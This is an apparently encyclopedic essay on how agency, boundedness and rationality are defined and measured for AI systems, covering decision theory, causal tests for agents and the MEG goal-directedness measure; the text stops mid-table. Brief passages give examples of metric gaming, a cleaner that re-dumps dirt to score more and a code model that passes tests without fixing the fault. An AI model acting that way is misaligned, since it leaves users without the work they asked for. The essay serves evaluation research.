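# Agency, boundedness and rationality as concepts for evaluating AI systems

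## Three questions about an AI system: does it pursue goals, what limits it, and does it choose well?

Researchers use the concepts of agency, boundedness and rationality to describe and judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Agency concerns whether a system pursues goals. Boundedness concerns the limits it works under, such as how much it can observe and how long it can compute. Rationality concerns how well it forms beliefs and chooses actions. Philosophers, biologists and economists shaped these concepts to describe people, organisms and firms before AI researchers adopted them. When an AI system fails at a task, an evaluator can often explain the failure in terms of any of the three, and each explanation would require a different fix.

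A small failure shows the difficulty of answering these questions. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) gave language models simulated blocks and a noisy tool for measuring them. They told the models that the readings were noisy and that repeated measurement would improve an estimate. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has long since replaced, had to build two towers of roughly equal height from five blocks. It measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then built a poor pair of towers from the single readings anyway. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, although no block in the experiment was taller than that.

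The transcript is consistent with three explanations for the poor towers. The model may not have been pursuing the goal, perhaps because it was working towards something else. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained such models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage careful measuring. Or the model may have lacked the ability, since there are fifteen ways to split five blocks into two towers, and comparing them using noisy readings may have been too hard for it. Or it may have been trying, and had the ability, but chosen badly by stopping at one reading when another would have taken only one more step. A developer who believes the model was not trying will look at what the training rewarded. One who suspects a lack of ability will look for a stronger model or more computing time, and one who blames the choice will want a better rule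 for when to stop measuring.

### The vocabulary of choice

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, has four terms that help describe such a system precisely. An observation is whatever reaches the system at one moment, here a reading such as 9.65 cm. An action is whatever the system does, such as measuring a block or putting one block on another. The environment is what the actions affect and the observations come from, here a simulated table of blocks whose true heights the system never sees directly. A policy is the rule, possibly involving chance, that the system uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. "Measure each block once, then build" and "measure each block ten times, then build" are both policies, but the second gives more accurate height estimates. Single readings of a 9 cm block have a standard deviation of 0.9 cm around the true height, while averages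 of ten readings have a standard deviation of about 0.3 cm.

Capability is what a system can do when it makes full use of its abilities, which may be more than it does on a given occasion. For example, a model that estimates heights well when that is its only task has this capability even if it doesn't use it while building a tower.

To compare policies an evaluator also needs a standard. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how good that outcome is by the standard in question; for two towers that should be equal, the number could be the height of the lower one. Since an action can usually lead to more than one outcome, the quantity to compare is expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an action with possible outcomes x₁ to xₙ, probabilities p₁ to pₙ and a utility function u, that is

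p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes two bets. In the better one, you lose €10 or win €20 with equal probability. If utility is money, its expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. The worse one has the same stakes, but you lose two times in three, so its expected utility is ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0. Someone who takes the better bet and loses €10 has still chosen well. Similarly, a careful builder with a noisy measuring tool will sometimes produce a bad tower through bad luck, so a single poor result is weak evidence for any diagnosis.

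### An agent that need not be any good

AI researchers have a very spare notion of an agent, which needs little more than observations, actions and time. In 1995 two computer scientists, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, counted as an agent any physical thing that an observer chooses to describe by what it perceives and what it does. They call an observation a percept. By time t the agent has received a history of percepts, Oᵗ, and a mapping that they call the agent function takes each such history to an action from the set A of available actions:

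f : Oᵗ → A.

The action may be null, for instance while the agent is still deciding what to do. The environment has a state at each moment. One function determines the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and another filters the current state into the percept the agent receives. The agent and environment together generate a history of states, and a utility function assigns that history a number. In this scheme, the utility function is outside the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent may or may not contain a representation of it.

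An agent function is nearly the same as a policy, except that a policy may also spread probability over several actions, while the function picks one. Neither has to choose well. Russell and Subramanian are concerned first with what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all". They deliberately left out reasoning and treat planning and inference as means of finding the right thing to do, so researchers who believe a machine can act well without them are free to build one. On this view, a machine that always stacks the two nearest blocks, whatever their heights, is an agent.

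*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's leading AI textbook, illustrates the mapping from percept histories to actions with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The cleaner perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. One simple agent function is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. As a table, this function has four rows for histories of one percept, sixteen for histories of two, and 4ᵗ for histories of length t. Filling in the action column differently gives a different agent, including one that never cleans. Russell and Norvig accept that even a pocket calculator could be viewed as an agent that displays "4" after the percept "2 + 2 =", but they doubt that this would help anyone understand the calculator. They intend the concept of an agent as a tool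 for analysing systems and draw no sharp line between agents and everything else.

### The rational agent

Good choice enters with the textbook's central idea. For Russell and Norvig, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a rational agent acts so as to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. The chapter on agents spells this out: for every possible percept history, a rational agent selects the action that it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given that history and whatever built-in knowledge it has. The performance measure does the work of a utility function. In the notation of Russell and Subramanian, if V(f) is the expected utility of the state histories that an agent function f produces, then a perfectly rational agent has the function

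f_opt = argmax V(f),

which is the function with the highest value among all possible agent functions. They add that no real agent meets this standard in a non-trivial environment, because computing takes time, and they propose bounded optimality (running the best program that the given machine can run) in its place.

Whether the vacuum cleaner is rational depends on the measure. If each clean square earns one point at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean, the simple cleaner is rational because no other agent can expect to score higher. If the measure also subtracts a point for every move, the same cleaner, with its table unchanged, is no longer rational. It keeps moving between two clean squares and ends with roughly 1,000 points, while a cleaner that stopped moving would have nearly 2,000. A careless measure can also make perverse behaviour rational. If points go to the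 amount of dirt cleaned up, the best plan is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back on it and clean again.

Rationality in this sense does not require luck or omniscience. Russell and Norvig imagine a man crossing an empty street in Paris when a cargo door falls off an airliner and crushes him. His decision to cross was still sensible. But they do not excuse someone who steps into a busy road without looking and so misses a truck, because looking was an available action and a rational agent would have done it first. Measuring a block a second time is also a way to gather information before deciding.

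### How the words run together

Russell and Norvig's textbook defines "agent" and "rational agent" separately, but the two are easily conflated in use. Russell and Norvig call rationality an "ideal concept of intelligence" and treat AI as the design of rational agents, and in their chapter on agents they promise principles for building "systems that can reasonably be called intelligent". In *Defining Intelligence*, an essay for the website Edge, Russell (2017) goes further, defining intelligence as the ability to act successfully and equating it with what economists call rationality. The computer scientist Jon Doyle had already linked the two in 1983, when he proposed to define AI as the computational study of rational behaviour. If an agent is a thing that acts, acting properly means acting rationally, and acting rationally is being intelligent, then one bad action seems to count against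 a system's agency, rationality and intelligence at once.

The convention seems right for design. A field that wants to build useful machines needs a goal, and Russell and Norvig point out that the standard of rationality is clearly defined and general, whereas human behaviour is the product of a complicated and largely unknown evolutionary history. The convention is much less helpful for diagnosis. An evaluator who takes "agent" to mean "rational agent" will conclude from the poor towers that Gemini 1.5 Pro was not an agent, and one who equates rationality with intelligence will conclude that it lacked the ability to measure blocks, but neither conclusion follows from what the model did.

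Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found no unified definition of a rational agent. Even on its own, "rational" can mean making the decision closest to a human's, reaching the best outcome, or reaching a good outcome in the shortest time. They also argue that language models look irrational because people judge them by metrics that differ from their training goals. This is probably too sweeping, since a model can also make plain errors by the standard of its own training. But the mismatch does cause confusion, because a system can do just what its training rewarded and still fail a test of rationality that uses another measure.

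### Where the words come from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. In a very broad sense, anything that brings about change is an agent, such as acid acting on metal. Philosophers usually use "agency" more narrowly, to mean the performance of intentional actions. This idea has roots in Aristotle and Hume, and Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963) gave it its standard modern form. On their view, someone who turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar performs a single action, which is intentional when described as turning on the light but not when described as alerting the burglar.

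Scientists who study bacteria and small robots wanted a notion of agency that doesn't require intentions. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which draws on biology and cognitive science, asks whether a primitive cell pumping ions across its membrane might qualify as an agent. It describes an "explosion" of definitions after robotics entered cognitive science in the 1990s, including Russell and Norvig's, and objects that most rely on words such as "perception", "action" and "goal" that need defining themselves. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the usual view of agency across biology, philosophy and AI as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. This view requires more than the agent function, which maps percepts to actions and need not include a goal.

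Rationality reached AI through decision theory and economics. Aristotle described deliberation as a search for means to an already fixed end, so a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld gave a quantitative formula for cases in which several actions might achieve the goal or none is certain to. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that rational people maximise expected utility, and Frank Ramsey (1931) and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) formalised the idea. In economics, John Stuart Mill described "economic man" in 1844 as a self-interested maximiser, and Frank Knight added perfect foresight in 1921. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attention moved from how people reason to what they choose with Paul Samuelson's work in the 1940s. "Rational" could then describe a pattern of choices regardless of the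 process that produced it, which makes the term easy to apply to a machine.

The American social scientist Herbert Simon objected to the abilities that economists attributed to "economic man". *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953), written for the RAND Corporation, offered a model of rational choice for organisms "of limited computational ability". The published version (Simon, 1955) opens with economic man, whom traditional theory credits with clear and voluminous knowledge, stable preferences, and enough computational skill to find the best option available. Simon wanted to replace him with a chooser who has only the information and computing power that organisms actually possess. The term "bounded rationality" followed in the 1957 book *Models of Man*, though *Simon and the Sirens* (Daston, 2015) notes that Simon traced the idea to earlier work. *Rationality, bounded* (Simon,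 2008), an encyclopedia article, defines the term as rational choice that takes into account the decision-maker's limits of knowledge and computational capacity. This definition combines the chooser's limits with a standard for the choice. An evaluator of AI systems has reason to separate the two, since a deadline or a small memory limits a system whether or not anyone judges its decisions.

Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Boundedness means working under limits on information, time, memory or computation. Rationality is how well a system's beliefs and choices meet a stated standard, given the information it has.

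## Agency: what makes a system an agent, and who decides

A system must do more than turn observations into actions to steer outcomes towards a goal, but researchers disagree about how much more. Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions. The system must be an individual, distinct from its surroundings. It must be a source of activity in those surroundings, not just be acted on by them. And it must regulate this activity by a goal or norm that it can fail to meet, which excludes a planet obeying gravity. Abel and colleagues build on this definition but list adaptation as a fourth condition, meaning that the system adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of the goal. Barandiaran and colleagues treat adaptation as part of regulating by a norm. Listing it separately is useful for AI, because a system can have a goal and still be unable to adjust when circumstances change.

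The original conditions come with examples that meet some or all of them. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremor, but the tremor serves no goal of theirs. A kitten warming up against its mother is an individual, and the warmth keeps it alive, but the mother supplies the warmth. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

Being the source of an action proved the hardest to define. Energy use fails as a criterion because a gliding bird uses very little energy even when it is acting. Statistical measures of influence also fail, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way for most of the descent. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on modulation, meaning that an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other, as the diver does by jumping.

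The table applies the four conditions to a rock, two thermostats and a language model with tools, which are programs the model can call to do things such as search the web or edit files.

| System | Boundary | Source of its actions | Goal | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock rolling downhill | Its surface, which it does nothing to maintain | No, gravity moves it | None that it could fail to meet | None |
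| Working thermostat | Its casing, or the casing plus the heater | Yes, in that it switches the heater | Its owner's | To room temperature only |
| Thermostat stuck on "heat" | Same as the working one | Barely, since its signal never changes | Its owner's, which it now fails to serve | None |
| Language model with tools | Unclear: the network alone, or also its instructions, memory and tools | Yes, once a user sets a task | Its user's and developer's, at least at first | To what it reads during the task, while its network stays fixed |

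Whether a system counts as an agent depends largely on whether its goals may come from outside it. Barandiaran and colleagues think an agent's goals must come from the agent itself. A cell has to keep its chemistry running or it falls apart, so some conditions are good or bad for the cell itself, whatever an observer thinks. A cold room makes no difference to the thermostat, only to its owner. By this standard neither thermostat is an agent, and the language model probably isn't one either, because failing a task leaves its network intact. They don't restrict agency to living things, though. Any network of processes that sustain one another could qualify, including patterns of brain activity or social habits.

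Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, require less of an agent. Their concept of functional agency requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, to represent how actions relate to outcomes, and to adapt when that relation changes. Someone else may set the objective. They exclude the thermostat because it has no model of outcomes and doesn't adapt. They attribute a low degree of functional agency to language models, which learn correlations between prompts and responses and adjust to the conversation so far. Because their definitions differ, the two groups could disagree about whether a language model is an agent even if they agreed on every fact about it.

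### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached such cases by asking how an observer can best predict the system. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts its behavior from the laws of physics and its material make-up. One who takes the design stance assumes that the system will work as designed. One who takes the intentional stance treats the system, in Dennett's words, "as if it were a rational agent", works out which beliefs and desires it should have, and expects it to act on them. On Dennett's view, an observer may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict it.

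Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices*. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws give us directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. Their example of a game-playing computer is the policy network of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's go program. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts its moves well. This holds even when the network plays without searching ahead, so the intentional stance can be useful even for a purely reactive system.

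A thermostat stuck on "heat" is easier to predict from the fault than from any goal. When a language model is repairing a program, an observer who assumes it is trying to make the tests pass will usually predict its next edit far better than one who works from its billions of weights. But how useful a description is depends on the observer's background knowledge and on how efficiently the observer can apply each stance, as Orseau and colleagues accept.

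### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. A device, in their sense, is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. To describe a system as an agent, an observer instead names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for it, with some chance of error at each step. The observer begins with even odds, then works out how probable the system's outputs are on each hypothesis. M_d is that probability averaged over many possible devices, and M_g is the average over many possible goals. Bayes' rule then gives

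P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible devices were the roughly 10¹⁴ rules that pick the next move from the last move and whatever is directly ahead. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by more than 900 to one. The method can also recognise an agent that pursues its goal inefficiently. In another run the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, and was still classed as an agent because the balloon was so hard to reach that no simple reflex explained the route well.

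The results also depend on which descriptions the observer allows. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall came out as a device, but the list of goals did not include "avoid walls". Purely random movement came out as a device with probability 0.92. Both hypotheses explained it badly, but the calculation has no third option. The prior also matters. If the observer counts every possible computer program as a device, any agent can be rewritten as a device with a limited increase in complexity. If the observer penalises programs that take long to run, nearly everything may look like an agent, and Orseau and colleagues suggest a handicap on goals to compensate. They call their definition of agency relative, which seems right.

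### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider. They also point out that when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is already so simple that a goal can't make the description any shorter. They propose a causal test, under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently.

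Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change will start to choose left. A mouse that keeps choosing right fails the test. The experimenter makes the change in every trial so that the mouse can learn about it, and waits until the mouse's behaviour settles.

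In the formal version, each variable in a causal model has a mechanism, a second variable that determines how the first responds to the others. The mechanism of the mouse's choice is its policy, and the mechanism of its position is how slippery the ice is. If the policy responds to changes in the ice or in the location of the cheese, the choice is a decision. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses experiments that make such changes to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals they serve.

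If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, its thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy no longer changes.

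It is less clear how to apply the test to a language model with tools. Suppose a command that used to save a file now deletes it. The model receives the result and stops using the command, although its network has not changed. If its policy is a rule that covers every possible history of observations, the model has followed the same policy and only applied it to a new history. If its policy is how it behaves during this task, the policy has changed and the model passes.

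### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel and colleagues argue that this sort of dependence is general. They claim that deciding whether a system meets each of the four conditions requires an arbitrary prior choice. Together the four choices make up a reference frame, and any measurement of agency is relative to that frame.

To illustrate the boundary, Abel and colleagues use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, a researcher can treat a whole neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers, and the optimal policy may differ between the two. But I think most people would say that the person and the person with the stick are two systems, and that whether one is an agent doesn't depend on whether the other is. A parcel weighs more with its wrapping, but that doesn't make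 weight a matter of perspective. Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that boundaries are a special case, and reply that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

Barandiaran and colleagues would reject the premise, since a cell produces its own membrane and so draws its own boundary. They add that if every agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. This regress is a problem for the view that observers make things into agents, but not for the view that observers only choose which system to describe.

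Abel and colleagues start from the premise that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which variables are in the causal model. They quote Kenton and colleagues, who say that discovering an agent is "relative to a frame" in this sense. However, some models are incomplete. If a model of a collapsing wall leaves out the wrecking ball, the wall may look like the source of its own movement, and the model should be fixed by adding the ball. To show that agency itself is relative, one would need two accurate models that give opposite answers about whether there is an agent. Abel and colleagues claim that two plausible choices of variables can give opposite answers, but they don't work through an example.

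The premise about goals is the strongest. Any behaviour is consistent with some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° could have the goal of outputting 20°. A utility function that gives every outcome zero fits every system, even a rock, because no action is ever a mistake. So an observer needs some further principle, such as simplicity or, following Dennett, usefulness, to decide which goals are meaningful. As it stands, though, this is a point about evidence. Behaviour in one setting doesn't settle what the goal is, but experiments in other settings can narrow it down, as Abel and colleagues mention. Whether every possible experiment would still leave something open depends on what goals are. If a goal is only a useful description, it is relative to whoever finds it useful. If goals come from what a system needs to keep itself going, as Barandiaran still maintains in *Emergence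 and Autonomous Agency* (2025), they don't depend on an observer. So the premise supports relativity only if we already accept something like Dennett's view.

On adaptation, Abel and colleagues cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A fixed policy adapts in the sense that it responds to its inputs, but not in the sense of changing its response to the same input. "Adaptive" is incomplete until we say to what, just as "soluble" is incomplete until we say in what. Sugar dissolves in water but not in oil, and both are facts about sugar. Likewise, it is a fact that the thermostat adapts to room temperature but not to a rewired heater. Evaluators can also have a reason to care about one kind of adaptation over another. For example, if they are worried that a system will find its way around a new obstacle, it matters whether the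 system adapts when the effects of its actions change.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a formal proof and a mathematical definition of a reference frame to future work. This gap matters because agency does not yet have the kind of rules that physics has for velocity. Velocity is relative to a frame, but physics has exact rules for converting it from one frame to another, which we can use to tell when two different measurements agree. Still, the argument establishes that a verdict such as "this thermostat is an agent" is incomplete until we know the boundary, the variables and the tests behind it.

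### Recent attempts at an objective condition

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, complain that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective, so that it could no longer be an objective feature of a system. That is an unwelcome consequence for them, but it doesn't show that any of the premises is false. They propose instead a condition that any agent must meet, whatever else agency requires. They sort systems into three classes. A Class I system reacts to its current input and has no memory. A Class II system has memory but processes its input by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the system's own activity changes the rule:

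R_t = T_t[I_t] and T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t),

where I is the input, R the response, T the rule and G the way in which responses alter the rule (they also allow for random noise). Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

They simulated one system of each class: a thermostatic switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past inputs), and a memristor with added circuitry that adjusts its sensitivity to its own recent activity. When they fed in a signal of steadily rising frequency, the ordinary memristor's sensitivity soon became constant, while the adaptive one's kept changing.

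But G never changes. If we count T as part of the system's memory instead of as its rule, the same system has a fixed rule and a memory, which puts it in Class II. Kagan and colleagues have no independent way to tell memory from rule. They list on/off thermostats under Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats, which are also on/off devices, under Class II. A language model with tools would be in Class II if its network is the rule, and arguably in Class III if the rule includes the text it writes and then reads back. So their condition seems to need the kind of prior choice that Abel and colleagues describe.

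In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton describe a system by how far it has each of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They don't look for a canonical definition of agency. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the floor for dust has several, so they see little reason to deny that it is an agent, as long as we keep its limitations in mind. A grain of sand in a current is different in kind, even if it traces the same path as the vacuum cleaner. Such a profile may also suit governance, where different capacities call for different rules.

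### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

We can try to measure how strongly a system's behaviour points to a particular goal without settling what an agent is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG builds on Dennett's idea that a goal is worth attributing to a system if it helps to predict the system's behaviour, and measures how much the goal helps.

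In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, sees which of them contains cheese, and goes to one. The calculation runs as follows.

1. Choose the decision to study, here left or right, and a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name. These policies represent mice that pursue cheese with every level of competence, and nothing else. For a single decision they choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β can be any number. A β of zero gives random choice, and a large β almost always gives the best action.
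3. Find the β whose policy best predicts what the real mouse does, scoring each prediction by the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the mouse's actual choice.
4. Subtract the score of someone who guesses at random.

With n available actions, this comes to

MEG = max over β of E[log₂ π_β(action | observation) − log₂(1/n)],

where π_β is the policy from step 2 and E is the average over what the real mouse does. If there are several decisions, their terms add up. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin.

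| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Calculation | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 × log₂ 1 + 1 | 1 bit |
| 80% of the time | 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1 | about 0.28 bits |
| Half the time | 0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 1 | 0 bits |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their scores are 0.69 for the first mouse and 0.19 for the second. Dividing by 0.693 converts these to 1 and 0.28 bits. For the second mouse, the best β is the natural logarithm of 2, which gives the cheese side a probability of exactly 0.8. They label this policy 0.8, as if that were its expected utility. Its expected utility with these payoffs is 0.6, but this doesn't affect the score. The mouse that takes the cheese 80% of the time scores much less than 0.8 because a random guess would already be right half the time.

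Three properties follow. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, because halving β compensates. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions and options, because a longer task gives more opportunity to see evidence of a goal. Raw scores from long and short tasks therefore aren't comparable.

Oddly, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese, with a negative β. To separate seeking from avoiding, one can put a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than chance.

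The score depends heavily on the choice of goal. Take a thermostat that can only switch a heater on or off, in a room that is too cold half the time and too warm the other half. If utility is +1 for the action that brings the room closer to the set temperature and −1 for the other, a working thermostat scores 1 bit and one stuck on "heat" scores 0. But if utility is +1 whenever the heater is on, the stuck thermostat scores 1 bit. More generally, any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing whatever it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very informative. With a model that uses tools, it makes more sense to measure effects outside the model, such as whether a program passes its tests. Even then, the evaluator must be able to run different policies in the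 same environment, not just examine records of past behaviour.

### Missing cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measures of this kind are not objective. They first consider the example with the cheese removed. Every route is then equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. They conclude that any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. In a footnote they concede that MEG is 0 in this case, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is a weak objection, because equal scores of zero mean only that the behaviour gives no evidence either way.

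A better objection is that a hungry mouse searching everywhere for cheese that isn't there also scores 0, although it surely has a goal. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean there is no goal. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues works better here, because we can put cheese in the grid and see whether the mouse goes to it.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the mouse with a stone. The stone can't move, so its random behaviour and its optimal behaviour are the same. They admit that this may not be a problem for MEG, and it isn't, because a system with only one option always scores 0.

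In their third case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If both actions have the same expected utility, MEG is 0 even for a mouse that always turns left, because the most random policy is a coin toss, which predicts the mouse no better than chance. They think the result depends on how we model the situation, because the mouse's choices could lead to different states with the same utility, but the definition determines the result once we have fixed the utility function. The modeller only chooses which goal to test, and the same mouse would score 1 bit for the goal of entering the black hole from the left.

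That leads to their more serious problem, how finely to specify a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and a tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. The same behaviour often fits both a goal and a more detailed version of it. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policies in a small grid world where the rewarded area covered one square or was extended along the edges. As the area grew, the task became easier and MEG for the true goal fell. When they instead searched for whichever goal best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the policy headed for the nearest rewarded squares and so looked as if it wanted only those. This narrower goal therefore scored higher than the true one, which was to reach any part of the larger area.

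One reply is to run more experiments. If we block the nearest squares and the system goes to others in the area, the narrower goal no longer fits. Such experiments can separate any two goals that would lead to different behaviour in a situation we can set up, but there are always more goals to separate, and with real systems we can't set up every situation. Rajcic and Søgaard also suggest that measuring goal-directedness relative to capability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could deal with the stone and the black hole. Even with that measure, we wouldn't know how finely to specify the goal.

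Another possibility is to look inside the system. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) fine-tuned an older Meta language model with feedback on either one random token (a word or part of a word) in each text or every token. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell the two kinds of training apart, even on a different set of mathematics problems. But Xu and Rivera assume that sparse feedback makes a model more goal-directed, and the experiment doesn't test this.

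Rajcic and Søgaard tried something similar with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A classifier given the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. They take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly. The result is only weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's work, because they used activity instead of weights and were trying to measure how goal-directed a model was, not which goal it had.

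Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with several agents. They note that even two mice reacting to each other make the causal model circular, and that the known methods for solving such cases need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. They are still open to using measures like MEG as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. For a language model that repairs software, a researcher would have to say whether the goal being evaluated is to pass the tests or to fix the fault, and include some cases where a model could do one without the other.

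## Rationality: consistent beliefs, consistent preferences and successful action

A system can have a goal and still pursue it imperfectly. The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, for example, goes the wrong way the other 20%. Before calling that irrational, an evaluator has to say what kind of mistake it is. Several kinds are possible even in an ordinary decision, such as whether to take an umbrella.

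Philosophers distinguish epistemic rationality, which concerns beliefs, from practical rationality, which concerns actions. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi link this division to AI researchers' distinction between rational reasoning and rational behaviour. Suppose Maya hates getting wet and reads a reliable forecast of a 90% chance of rain. Her belief is at fault if she stays convinced that the day will be dry, whereas her action is at fault if she accepts the forecast but leaves her umbrella at home. Gemini 1.5 Pro's poor towers look more like a fault in action, since the model recommended repeating the measurements but didn't repeat them.

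An evaluator can also ask how Maya reached her decision, or look only at what she decided. If she takes the umbrella because a coin landed heads, she does the right thing by a bad method. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi observe that AI researchers mostly judge the result, because behaviour is easier to observe than reasoning. However, one good decision is only weak evidence that the next will be good.

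Whether Maya acts rationally also depends on whether we judge her by her own beliefs or by the facts. Suppose the forecast gives a 5% chance of rain, she leaves her umbrella at home, and a storm soaks her. Her choice was rational given her beliefs, although given the facts she should have taken the umbrella. Judging by the facts measures success, which is partly luck. Judging by beliefs is fairer but lenient, because someone who ignores every forecast can act exactly as their beliefs recommend and still get wet often.

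Coherence is consistency among a system's probabilities or among its preferences. It is easier to check than the accuracy of the system's beliefs because an evaluator needs only the system's answers, not the facts. Much of the formal theory of rationality is about coherence.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is an option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery too. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. X ≿ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. If X ≿ Y but not Y ≿ X, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, it is indifferent. The philosopher Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states the four axioms in this form:

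| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries | For all X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X |
| Transitivity | Preferences carry over along a chain | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is better | If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z |
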